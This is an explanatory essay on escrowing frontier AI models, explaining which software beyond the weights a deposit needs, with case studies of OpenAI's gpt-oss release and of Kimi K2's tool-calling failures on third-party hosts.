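# What an escrowed frontier AI model needs besides its weights

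## What a model escrow promises and how a deployed model produces an answer

In an escrow, an independent third party holds an asset on behalf of two or more others and hands it over when an agreed event occurs. House buyers use escrow for deposits, and companies that depend on licensed software use it for source code, in case the supplier fails. Model escrow would do the same for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The depositor, either the developer or the state with authority over it, gives a copy of the model to an escrow holder, which keeps it sealed. The recipient is a state or company that depends on the developer's live service, and it has no access to the copy while that service runs. If the depositor cuts off the service in breach of the agreement, the release condition is met and the escrow holder gives the recipient the copy.

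People who discuss model escrow usually have the weights in mind. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and for a frontier model they take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. They are the most expensive part to produce and the part a thief would want. But a recipient couldn't use them to answer a question without a good deal of software, much of which the developer wrote for its own use. The deposit is everything the depositor hands to the escrow holder, including the weights, and the value of the promise depends on how much of that software the deposit includes.

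### Why a state would ask for one

Several proposals for governing advanced AI ask most states to refrain from building frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) models one institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency and another on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. The AI versions need some counterpart to that promise. "Chips for Peace", a framework published by the law and security outlet Lawfare, pairs domestic regulation with a commitment to share the benefits of safe frontier systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a US research institute that expects superintelligence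 to be catastrophic if it comes too early, would halt dangerous capability work while preserving access to current applications.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what states could share into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They think access is relatively tractable, and a leading state could make it conditional on common safety standards. They also note that some arrangements create dependencies that the leading state can later exploit. Escrow fits two of their categories, since it begins as an access arrangement and becomes a transfer of resources if the depositor breaks that arrangement.

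The bargain can be lopsided. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a sketch whose author expects its specifics to be wrong, a group of democracies builds advanced AI jointly. To stay in good standing, outside states train no model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission. In return they get a share of equity, promises to respect their sovereignty, and cheap but restricted access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. A state that has let its researchers leave and bought no chips for five years cannot quickly restart a programme, but its API access can be cut off in an afternoon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a hosting developer keeps, including limiting usage, changing safeguards, revoking access and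 discontinuing the model.

The worry became real in June 2026, when US export controls shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the US developer Anthropic. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates the shutoff from 12 to 30 June. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey complain that Europe's strongest cyber capability now depends on a foreign government's discretion. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that month, records fears of an American "kill switch" and says other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Leicht (2026) goes further in *The Moonshot*, concluding that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI, though he still thinks access deals and mutual dependence offer the best chance of a good outcome.

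Other measures can also strengthen a promise of access. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to write access guarantees, and the conditions for suspending them, into bilateral agreements. In a newsletter post on middle powers, Forethought suggests hosting data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, buying large stakes in those companies, and, much later, demanding kill switches that would let allies disable American data centres if access stopped. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* recommends local data centres and a credible ability to switch to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

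A recipient that loses access to a model can complain about a broken agreement or retaliate with a kill switch, but neither gives it a working model. An open-weight model does, though probably a weaker one than it lost. Only escrow offers the lost model itself. The value of escrow depends on which uses need a frontier model and which need only "good enough" AI, a question the Stanford memo leaves open. If open-weight models stay close to the frontier, escrow adds little. If the gap widens, an escrowed copy offers substantial protection, but the depositor would have to deposit each new model to keep it current.

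As of October 2026, there is no public record of any state holding another state's frontier model in escrow. Two published designs are similar. If the technique proves feasible, Forethought's sketch would encrypt the joint project's weights and distribute parts among the founding members. Two-thirds of them, or six of the nine it names, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The United States could not do so alone, and it could not stop six other founders from doing so.

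The other design, also called escrow, holds resources rather than a model. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of other states. It could hand money, assets or perhaps computing power to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They see three difficulties: deciding when the United States should get the resources back, setting a stake large enough to matter to a country that powerful AI has made far richer, and preventing that country from taking the stake back by force. They place the scheme far outside current policy.

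Model escrow is still vulnerable to force, since a depositor strong enough to ignore its promise may also be strong enough to sabotage the holder. The question of how much to deposit is different, though, because forfeiting money hurts the depositor whether or not anyone else can spend it, while forfeiting a model matters only if the recipient can run it. A depositor could therefore hand over complete, correct weights and give up almost nothing by leaving out what makes them useful. It may have a legitimate reason to do so. The MAIAM paper notes that a developer loses all control over a copy once someone else has the weights, and the new owner can remove safety mechanisms, connect the model to tools and pass it on. Because release cannot be undone, a cautious depositor will want to deposit as little as possible.

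### One request through a live service

The easiest way to see what a thin deposit would lack is to follow a single request. Suppose a port authority pays for a hosted assistant, and on 7 October 2026 an employee types, "How many days until our server certificate expires?" A certificate is a file that proves a server's identity until a set date. The service includes a tool that can look up the port's certificates.

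The service puts a system prompt in front of the question before sending both to the model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which might include today's date, a tone to adopt, and a description of each tool the model may use. The weights can't supply the date, because training ended months earlier. Neither the text of the system prompt nor the code that fills in its changing parts is in the weights.

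The service now has several separate items, but the model accepts one continuous sequence. A chat template, usually a short script, arranges the items in a fixed order and adds special markers that show where each message starts and ends and whose it is. The developer trained the model on sequences in exactly this form, so a different layout gives it unfamiliar input even when the words are identical. The template is often stored in the same folder as the weights, which makes it easy to mistake for part of them.

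Next the tokenizer cuts the sequence into tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed table. The weights include a row of values for each entry in that table, so with the wrong table the engine would fetch the wrong rows and the model would receive nonsense. The table and its rules are stored in files separate from the weights. The context is all the tokens the model has before it at a given moment, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take. Everything the model can use to answer the port's question is in either the context or the weights.

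The next step, the calculation, is the only one that uses the model's weights. An inference engine (anyone can download vLLM or SGLang, for example) loads the weights onto the chips and passes the context through the model's layers, which consist mostly of multiplications of large matrices. The model code specifies which layers there are and how they connect. Low-level routines called kernels, each written for one operation on one kind of chip, do the multiplying. The engine may also use quantization, which stores the weights or computes with them in fewer bits per number. This saves memory and can slightly shift the results. The model code, engine and kernels are software separate from the weights, and a deposit may or may not contain them. The output of the calculation is one score for each entry in the tokenizer's table.

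A sampler, normally a component of the engine, turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the operator has set a temperature *T*, the usual rule is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the sampler picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. Operators often also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. These settings change how the model behaves, and they too are stored outside the weights, in a configuration file or the service's code. The engine adds the chosen token to the context and runs the calculation again for the next one, so in the basic procedure an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Engines keep intermediate results in memory between rounds and process many users' requests together. Without these techniques,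 a large model would be far too slow to serve.

For the port's question, the model first produces a request to use the lookup tool. The request is a few tokens of text that give the tool's name and the server's name in a format the model learned in training. A parser has to recognise the format and extract the name and arguments. The harness then executes the call. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. The tool consults the port's records and returns 19 November 2026. The parser, the harness and the tool are all separate from the weights. If the parser fails to recognise the format, no lookup happens, even if the request was sensible.

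The harness adds the date to the conversation as a new message, and the template, tokenizer and engine run again. The context now contains both dates, so the model can produce the answer, 43 days. This example needs only two passes, but an agent working through a large software project may need hundreds, and its harness must also select what to drop or condense as the context window fills.

Finally, the tokenizer turns the answer's tokens back into text, and a safety classifier screens it. Many services also screen the incoming request. The classifier is a separate model, or a smaller probe attached to the main one, and it can block what it flags. It has its own learned weights, so an escrow deposit could leave it out and still meet the wording of a contract that promises "the model's weights". If the classifier doesn't block the answer, the service returns it to the employee.

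### Four standards a deposit could meet

"Complete" can mean at least four things, and a contract that does not choose between them invites the depositor to choose the cheapest.

The lowest standard is that the recipient can load the deposited model on its own hardware, enter a prompt and get fluent text back. This requires the weights, the model code, the tokenizer and a working inference engine. Fluent text makes a good demonstration but is weak evidence that the model is running correctly, because a model with a slightly wrong template or a faulty kernel can still write grammatical prose.

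A stricter standard is that the model rebuilt from the deposit matches reference outputs, which the depositor recorded from the live service along with their inputs. The recipient or an inspector feeds the same inputs to the rebuilt copy and compares the results. The wording need not be identical, because sampling is random and different chips round numbers differently. A workable test checks whether the scores the two copies give to the same tokens, or their success rates over many runs, agree within a tolerance that the parties set beforehand.

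The third standard is that the deposit reproduces deployed capability, meaning what users of the developer's live service can get the model to do, at usable speed and cost. Speed matters because an agent that has to generate 200,000 tokens for a job takes a little over an hour at 50 tokens a second, but nearly 28 hours at 2 tokens a second. The slower copy would be useless to a ministry that needed the result by the afternoon, even if every token were right.

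Suppose the escrow holder releases a deposit to the port authority's government, and it contains the weights, the tokenizer, the template, the engine and a thousand reference outputs. One of those outputs is from the certificate exchange, but the depositor started the recording after the lookup, so the input already contains both dates. The rebuilt copy answers 43 days, as the live service did, and also matches the other 999 outputs, so the deposit meets the second standard. Then an employee types the original question into the copy. The deposit has no system prompt to supply the current date and no harness to run the lookup, so the copy can only guess a number or admit that it does not know. The deposit fails the third standard even though its weights are correct and the copy matched every reference output. The test would have caught the gap if the depositor had recorded the exchange from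 the employee's first message, so whoever picks the reference outputs also decides how much the test can reveal.

The last standard is that the recipient can maintain the deposit without the depositor's help. Maintenance includes fixing faults, moving to new chips when the old ones wear out, updating tools and classifiers, and perhaps training the model further. It requires source code, build instructions and documentation, and for some purposes the training code and data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that the benefits of openly released models depend on whether developers share only the weights or also the training data, training code and documentation. A deposit can meet this standard and fail an earlier one, or the reverse. Compiled programs with no source code could reproduce everything on the day of release and become useless at the first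 change of hardware. A deposit with good source code and documentation might fail the speed test at first, but a capable recipient could repair it.

The standard a recipient should insist on depends on what it gave up. A state that fears an interruption of a few weeks can manage with a deposit that works when it is released, even if it is never repaired. A state that has permanently closed its own frontier programme needs a deposit it can keep running for years, which is much more to ask of a developer.

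## gpt-oss: what OpenAI published with the weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell them. No escrow was involved, but as with an escrowed model, strangers had to get the models working on their own machines from files and instructions alone. OpenAI wanted them to succeed, so the release is a good record of what a willing depositor thinks a stranger needs.

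OpenAI had an easier job than most depositors would. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) names 14 hosting companies and software projects that OpenAI worked with before launch, along with the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Groq. The recipient of a sealed deposit would not have the benefit of such preparation. The larger gpt-oss model also fits on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 GB of memory, whereas a frontier model may need many GPUs.

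### The inventory

OpenAI lists most of the package in the README, the introductory file of its code repository. The tests come from a separate OpenAI guide, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*.

| Item | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Come in three file layouts, one of them for Apple chips | Each layout works only with certain engines |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into token numbers and back | None stated |
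| Harmony guide and library | Lay out messages for the model and parse its replies | The guide contained an error at launch |
| Plain PyTorch code | Sets out the exact architecture in readable form | Needs at least four NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Optimised Triton code | Runs the larger model on one 80 GB GPU | Not meant for production |
| vLLM code | Serves the model to many users | OpenAI checked one particular version |
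| Browser and Python tools | Let the model search the web and run code | Examples only |
| Compatibility tests and evaluation scripts | Help a host find faults in its own copy | Passing does not prove that the copy is correct |

PyTorch is a widely used library for machine-learning code, and Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels.

The release lacked some of what OpenAI's own customers rely on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that some deployers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. OpenAI did not release the training data or training code. The browser tool needs an account with an outside search company, which no deposit can contain. The supplied Python tool does not keep variables between calls, although OpenAI trained the models with one that did.

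The instructions also depended on software that changes. To install vLLM, OpenAI directs users to a special build at a dedicated web address and to nightly builds of PyTorch, which its developers replace every day. In the launch-day README, preserved by the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, the steps for building the Triton version lack a line that installs the package of GPU kernels. The line appears in a later copy, probably because someone found the omission and told OpenAI. An escrow recipient may have nobody to tell, so a deposit should contain the builds as well as directions to them.

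### The tokenizer and its reserved numbers

The gpt-oss tokenizer uses byte pair encoding. Its table of tokens starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text and merges it into a new token with its own number. It repeats this until the table is as large as the makers want. To tokenize a new sentence, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. Common words usually become one token and rare words several. The tokenizer can encode any text because the single bytes remain in the table.

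The gpt-oss table has 201,088 entries. OpenAI's harmony guide gives the token numbers for a model's reply to the question "What is 2 + 2?" The visible answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", takes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Token 17 is the digit 2, 659 is a plus sign with the space before it, and 220 is a space alone.

For each entry in the table, the weights contain 2,880 numbers that represent the token as input and another 2,880 that score it as output. That makes 201,088 × 2,880 × 2, or about 1.16 billion numbers, which matches OpenAI's count for this part of the model. A table with the right number of entries in the wrong order would therefore load without an error.

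A subtler mistake is possible too. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends an older one that OpenAI made for GPT-4o, adding tokens for the harmony format. Someone who used the older tokenizer would get the right numbers for ordinary text, so a casual check would pass. Only the added tokens would be wrong. These are special tokens, the reserved numbers that stand for the template's message markers. The format uses seven:

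| Number | What the marker does |
|---|---|
| 200006 | Opens a message |
| 200005 | Introduces the channel, which sets who should see the message |
| 200003 | Introduces the data type of a tool call |
| 200008 | Separates the header from the content |
| 200007 | Closes a message |
| 200012 | Ends a tool call and tells the engine to stop |
| 200002 | Ends the final answer and tells the engine to stop |

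If a user types the characters that spell out a marker, a properly written service encodes them as several ordinary tokens, so the user can't forge a message that appears to come from the operator. This also means that the tokenizer must turn each real marker into its single reserved number. If it splits a real marker into ordinary tokens, the model receives punctuation where its training data had a boundary marker.

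### One tool call in harmony

Harmony is the chat template for gpt-oss. Each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order. The model also sorts its own messages into three channels, with reasoning in "analysis", most tool calls in "commentary", and answers for the user in "final".

Suppose the port authority's assistant ran on gpt-oss-120b. The harmony library first writes a system message, consisting of the opening marker, the word "system", the separator, the text and the closing marker. The text identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff of June 2024, today's date, the reasoning level and the three channels. Next is a developer message with the port's own instructions and a definition of the certificate tool, written in a notation like the programming language TypeScript.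 A user message with the employee's question about the certificate follows. The library then writes another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model generates its output from there.

The model first generates a message in the analysis channel, perhaps "Need the expiry date. Use the certificate tool." It then starts a second message, in the commentary channel. The header of the second message gives the certificate tool as the recipient and uses the data-type marker to label the content as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The content is the server's name, and the engine stops at the last token, 200012. The harness reads the recipient and the server's name, runs the lookup and adds a tool message containing 19 November 2026. The library opens another assistant message, and the engine runs the model on the whole sequence again. The model then outputs "43 days" in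 the final channel, followed by token 200002.

Most of this never reaches the employee. In OpenAI's "2 + 2" example the model generates 36 tokens, and the user sees eight.

OpenAI warns that the models "will not work correctly" without harmony, and the exchange shows why. Without the markers from its training, the model has no reliable sign of where the operator's instructions stop and the user's begin. The surrounding software also relies on the format. If the engine does not stop at token 200012, the model keeps generating past the tool call. If the parser does not recognise the channels, it may show private reasoning to the user. In its verification guide, OpenAI says that a wrongly formatted prompt will at least make tool calling worse and can cause compounding errors.

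Operators set the model's reasoning level to low, medium or high with one word in the system message. In OpenAI's tests on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong US high-school students, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, all with identical weights. The model defaults to medium, but the chat program in OpenAI's repository sets the level to low. A recipient who compared that program's answers with OpenAI's headline scores, which use the high level, could easily conclude that the deposit was faulty.

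### Passing the reasoning back

In the port example, only the reasoning from the first run records what the tool's result is for. If the harness deletes that reasoning to save space, the model starts the second run with a date but no record of why it was needed. The model would probably recover here because the question is simple, but it might lose the plan in a task with thirty tool calls, each chosen in light of earlier results.

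OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains which reasoning the harness should pass back to the model. While the model is still calling tools, the harness passes back all the reasoning since the last final answer. Once the model gives a new final answer, the harness drops that reasoning from later turns. The rule cannot be enforced through the weights, and a recipient could not work it out from them.

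Differences between hosts' interfaces also caused trouble. Many hosts offered gpt-oss through a standard request format that OpenAI had designed before reasoning models existed, and it had no field for reasoning. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that each provider therefore decided for itself how to handle reasoning. Some called the field "reasoning", which OpenAI recommended, and others called it "reasoning_content". A program that looks for one name and receives the other can lose the reasoning without raising an error.

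Users should not see gpt-oss's reasoning, because OpenAI did not train it to the same safety standard as final answers. In its own products, OpenAI uses another model to summarise its models' reasoning and block harmful content. The August package did not include that summariser, so a host that wanted the same behaviour had to build one.

Even OpenAI's descriptions of its format disagreed at first. It published a written guide and a software library, and the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had a chat template. Within days, users found several mismatches and reported them in a public discussion on OpenAI's page there. The template kept old reasoning that the guide told developers to drop. The default settings did not list token 200012 as a stop signal, and one user reported that the model "kind of goes off the rails" after a tool call. Another user thought the template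 was wrong because it disagreed with the guide about how earlier answers should end. An OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong and the library was right.

Public users can settle such questions quickly. Users of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, had to do so when its tool calls failed on other companies' servers. But an escrow recipient might open the deposit years later, when nobody at the depositor will answer. So the depositor should state which description is authoritative and include recorded exchanges as token numbers, so that the recipient can check its own rendering exactly.

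### What the model code adds

A weight file is a collection of named arrays of numbers. The names usually hint at which layer an array belongs to, and the shapes limit what the code can do with it, but the names and shapes do not determine the calculation.

The larger model has 36 layers. In each layer, the code rescales its input, runs a step called attention and adds the result to a running total of 2,880 numbers per token. It then does the same with a second step, called a mixture of experts. If the code rescaled after each step instead of before it, every array would still fit, but the results would be wrong.

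Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens. For each token, the code computes a query and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds in. Several units called heads do this in parallel. OpenAI describes each layer of gpt-oss-120b as having 64 heads, each with a query of 64 numbers. The heads share 8 sets of keys and values. The array that produces the queries is therefore 4,096 (64 × 64) numbers wide. The same width would also fit 32 heads of 128 numbers, and nothing in the array shows which is right.

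Some design choices are not recorded in the weights. In alternate layers, attention reaches back only 128 tokens, while in the others it covers the whole context, but the arrays in both kinds of layer have the same shapes. The position encoding lets the model determine how far apart tokens are by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on its position. The rotation uses a few constants and no learned numbers. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, the configuration stretches an original 4,096 positions by a factor of 32, to the full context of 131,072 tokens. A copy without the stretching would probably look fine on short prompts and get worse on long ones, where few people test.

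A mixture of experts replaces one large network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. gpt-oss-120b has 128 per layer. A component called the router scores each expert for the current token, and the code runs only the four with the highest scores. It converts those four scores into proportions that add up to one and uses them to combine the experts' outputs. The model therefore uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token. The router's array has 128 outputs but doesn't record that the code should choose four, so code that chose two, or that calculated the proportions over all 128 scores, would still run.

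Each expert uses a variant of a standard calculation called SwiGLU. In a footnote to the model card, OpenAI calls its version unconventional because it limits the size of some values and adds an extra connection. An engineer who worked from the textbook definition would get it wrong, so the plain PyTorch code is useful even though it is too slow for real service. Other engineers can copy its exact calculation and check their faster versions against it.

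### Storing a weight in 4.25 bits

OpenAI stored most of the weights in MXFP4, a quantized format that the Open Compute Project, an industry standards group, published in 2023. Each weight gets four bits, which can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. These values are far too coarse alone, so each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies every value in the block.

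Suppose the scale for a block is 1/64. The block can then store weights such as 2/64, which is 0.03125, and 3/64, which is about 0.0469, but nothing in between. An original weight of 0.04 becomes 0.0469. A block with smaller weights can use a smaller scale and so have finer steps. The cost of a block is

32 × 4 bits + 8 bits = 136 bits, and 136 / 32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

OpenAI's files store the four-bit values and the scales in separate arrays, with two values packed into each byte. An engine written for another model would lack the code to unpack them.

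The model's size follows from these numbers. OpenAI counts 116.83 billion weights in total, of which 114.71 billion are in the experts and their routers. At 4.25 bits each, these take about 60.9 billion bytes. OpenAI stores the 0.96 billion attention weights and the 1.16 billion weights in the token tables at 16 bits each, in a format called BF16, so they take another 4.2 billion bytes. The total is about 65.2 billion bytes, or 60.7 GiB (1 GiB is 1,073,741,824 bytes). OpenAI gives the size as 60.8 GiB. Small arrays such as the routers, which SemiAnalysis lists among those left at higher precision, probably explain the difference.

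If every weight took 16 bits, the model would need about 234 billion bytes, more than three and a half times as much. The plain PyTorch code converts everything to 16 bits, so it needs several GPUs. The Triton code includes a kernel that works on MXFP4 directly, so it needs only one 80 GB GPU. The kernel doesn't change which answers are correct, but it cuts the hardware cost to a quarter. A recipient whose chips had no such kernel would have to write one or buy the extra memory.

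Quantization usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because developers train a model at high precision and round it afterwards. OpenAI instead ran the last stages of training with the rounding in place, so the model could adapt to it. OpenAI published the expert weights only in MXFP4 and says it ran all its evaluations with the same quantization. Converting the files to 16 bits stores the same rounded values in a longer form, without recovering any precision. An escrow deposit should therefore contain the weights at the precision that users of the live service get. If the developer serves a four-bit version and deposits only a 16-bit one, the recipient has to redo the rounding, and may do it differently.

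### OpenAI's tests and what they prove

OpenAI gave hosts two kinds of test. One is a compatibility test, a script that sends a server requests that should lead to tool calls. It checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the server's response had the right structure. A good copy should produce 0 invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k.

These two measures come from running each case *k* times. In the usual definition, pass@k is the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

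pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With five attempts, a server passes the first measure if *p* is above about 37%, but it needs a *p* of about 98% to pass the second, pass^k. The stricter measure suits tool calling, because an agent that makes dozens of calls in one job can't rely on a server that drops one in ten.

OpenAI calls the script largely a smoke test, a quick check for obvious faults. A pass means that the implementation is probably correct, but it does not guarantee that the model's calculations are fully accurate or that the server is fully compatible with OpenAI's interfaces. For example, a server with a slightly faulty kernel could still call the weather tool correctly every time.

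For more confidence, OpenAI tells hosts to run its evaluation scripts and compare their scores with the published ones. The scripts attempt each AIME problem 16 times, each question in GPQA (graduate-level science) 8 times, and each case in HealthBench (realistic health conversations) once. If the scores are "similar," the host probably has a correct copy, but OpenAI does not say how close they must be.

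AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. At an accuracy of 92.5%, chance alone gives the score a standard error of up to 1.2 percentage points, so two correct copies could differ by two or three points. The test would reveal a serious fault, but one that lowered the score by a point or so could go unnoticed. The parties to an escrow should agree before release on how large a difference in score to allow, because afterwards the recipient will want a narrow margin and the depositor a wide one.

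### Nineteen hosts compared

By 2026 many companies were selling access to gpt-oss-120b, so it was possible to see how closely outsiders could reproduce one model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints that served it. An endpoint is one provider's offering of a model, with its own precision, settings and location.

Their quality score combines nine benchmarks and runs from 0 to 100. Endpoints scored from 73.8 to 78.6 overall, and from 41.5 to 51.0 on AIME 2025 alone. Speed varied much more, from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second.

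Gao and colleagues also measured fidelity by sending each endpoint 1,024 fixed prompts and comparing its token probabilities with those of a reference endpoint, on a scale where 100 means no difference. Thirteen endpoints averaged 99.7. The other six, which their providers sold as "Turbo" or "Fast" versions or labelled as using 8-bit arithmetic, averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on AIME 2025. The two groups did not differ on easier general-knowledge tests. The comparison resembles the second standard for a deposit, matching reference outputs. If the figures are right, most hosts reproduced one another closely, and a recipient who tested only with easy questions could miss a real loss of ability.

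The paper's numbers are inconsistent, however. The introduction and a table caption both give the AIME gap as 12.5 points, but the table itself lists 9.5. An appendix that should name the 19 endpoints names 24. Some of the spread may also be noise. With a single attempt at each of 30 problems, a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of about nine points, so the 9.5-point gap means little unless each endpoint made many attempts.

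All 19 endpoints scored well below the 80.0% that OpenAI reports at the default reasoning level, and the best came close to the 50.4% it reports at the low level. Gao and colleagues do not state which level they used. If they used low, the results fit OpenAI's, but if they used medium or high, all the endpoints were far worse than OpenAI's own copy, which would be a bigger problem than the 9.5-point gap between them.

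Gao and colleagues treat endpoints that run in BF16 as the full-precision reference, but OpenAI never published the expert weights in that precision, so a BF16 copy contains the same rounded weights as the original files. The "Turbo" group's lower scores could come from a second round of quantization, other changes those providers made for speed, or differences between inference engines. The study does not separate these causes.

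The study's reference is also weak. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss-120b through its own API at launch, so the study measured fidelity against a copy hosted by Cerebras, a chip maker. Thirteen endpoints that agree with Cerebras could share a mistake with it. A depositor that runs a live service can supply the missing reference by recording the probabilities its own copy gives to each token, but it has to do so while it is still willing to cooperate.

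## Kimi K2: tool calls that failed outside Moonshot's own service

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them through its own service, so customers can compare the original with other companies' copies. Buyers of gpt-oss could not do this at launch. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for each token. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026), a study of how to check hosted models, cites Moonshot's deployment guide, which lists 16 GPUs as the minimum for a 128,000-token context. Most customers can't afford that, so they buy access from Moonshot or another host.

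Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that K2's performance varied from host to host and that customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot had by then published a test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, which concentrates on tool calls. The test sends a host thousands of recorded conversations, each with a list of declared tools, and records whether the model calls a tool at the end. It also checks each call against the tool's schema, the developer's declaration of which arguments the tool accepts and their types. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, from the open-source testing toolkit EvalScope, describes the public part of the test set for a later version of the model, K2 Thinking. That part contains 2,000 conversations, half the total, and the answers from Moonshot's own service. The conversations average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000.

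### 218 valid calls instead of 1,286

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running this test on the September 2025 version of K2. The engineer loaded the published weights into vLLM and tried to match the results of Moonshot's service on about 4,000 requests.

| Copy | Ordinary answers | Tool calls | Invalid calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 2,679 | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
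| Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service | 2,659 | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM, first run | 3,705 | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | Not reported | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The first vLLM run produced about a sixth as many valid tool calls as Moonshot's service. The engineer found three causes, none of them in the weights.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the final markers that open the assistant's message. K2's template function has an option that adds them, much as the harmony library does for gpt-oss. The function did not declare this option by name but accepted it through a catch-all for extra settings. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template function only the options that the function declares by name, so it dropped this one without raising an error. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of starting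 a reply.

The engineer found this by building the prompt separately with K2's template function and sending the finished text to a lower-level vLLM interface, which bypassed vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then declared the option by name in K2's tokenizer configuration, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM so that it would recognise such options in future. It is hard to call either program defective, since vLLM's strictness was deliberate and K2's function worked as its programmers intended. An escrow holder with complete copies of both programs could still have had a deposit that did not work.

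The next cause appeared only in longer conversations. When the model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, the text part of its message is empty. vLLM converts every message's text into a list of labelled pieces, but K2's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list itself into the conversation, with brackets, quotation marks and labels, where there should have been nothing. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both forms. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, a hosting company's account of serving the later Kimi K2.5, describes a similar fault. Some customers' programs sent back earlier messages with an explicitly empty reasoning field, and the template inserted the word "none" into the prompt. Tool calls became less reliable, and Fireworks now deletes such fields before it builds the prompt.

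### Old identifiers

The third cause was vLLM's tool-call parser. K2 writes each call between special markers, with an identifier first and the arguments after it. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the identifier's format as `functions.{tool name}:{counter}`, where the counter starts at 0 and rises with every call in the conversation. If the third call went to a tool named `search`, its identifier would be `functions.search:2`.

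vLLM's parser got the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop, taking the second part, and dropping everything from the colon onward. Sometimes the model wrote an identifier with no full stop, such as `search:2`, so there was no second part to take. The parser then raised an error and discarded the whole call, although its name and arguments were readable.

K2 wrote these malformed identifiers because of the identifiers already in the conversation. Customers often continue a conversation that began on another company's model, so the old tool calls have identifiers in that model's style. Every earlier identifier should be in K2's own format, and when one isn't, K2 may write a similar one itself. Moonshot's staff told the engineer that this does not happen on Moonshot's service, which renames all the old identifiers before the conversation reaches the model.

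Hugging Face hosts a copy of Moonshot's tool-calling guide, which sets out the identifier format K2 should produce and shows how to parse it by hand. The renaming step, which applies to K2's input, was in service code that only Moonshot could see. The engineer recommended that other hosts add the same step and asked the vLLM project to make its parser more tolerant.

### After the fixes

The second run was far better, but the post gives two sets of results for it. The table reports 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, while the text reports 971 and 316. The two sets may come from different runs, since only 971 fits the post's claim of a 4.4-fold improvement. In both, about a quarter of the calls were invalid, compared with none on Moonshot's service.

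The table also scores how well the copy's decisions to call a tool matched those of Moonshot's service. Precision is the share of the copy's calls that were on requests where the service had also made a call, and recall is the share of the service's calls that the copy matched. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

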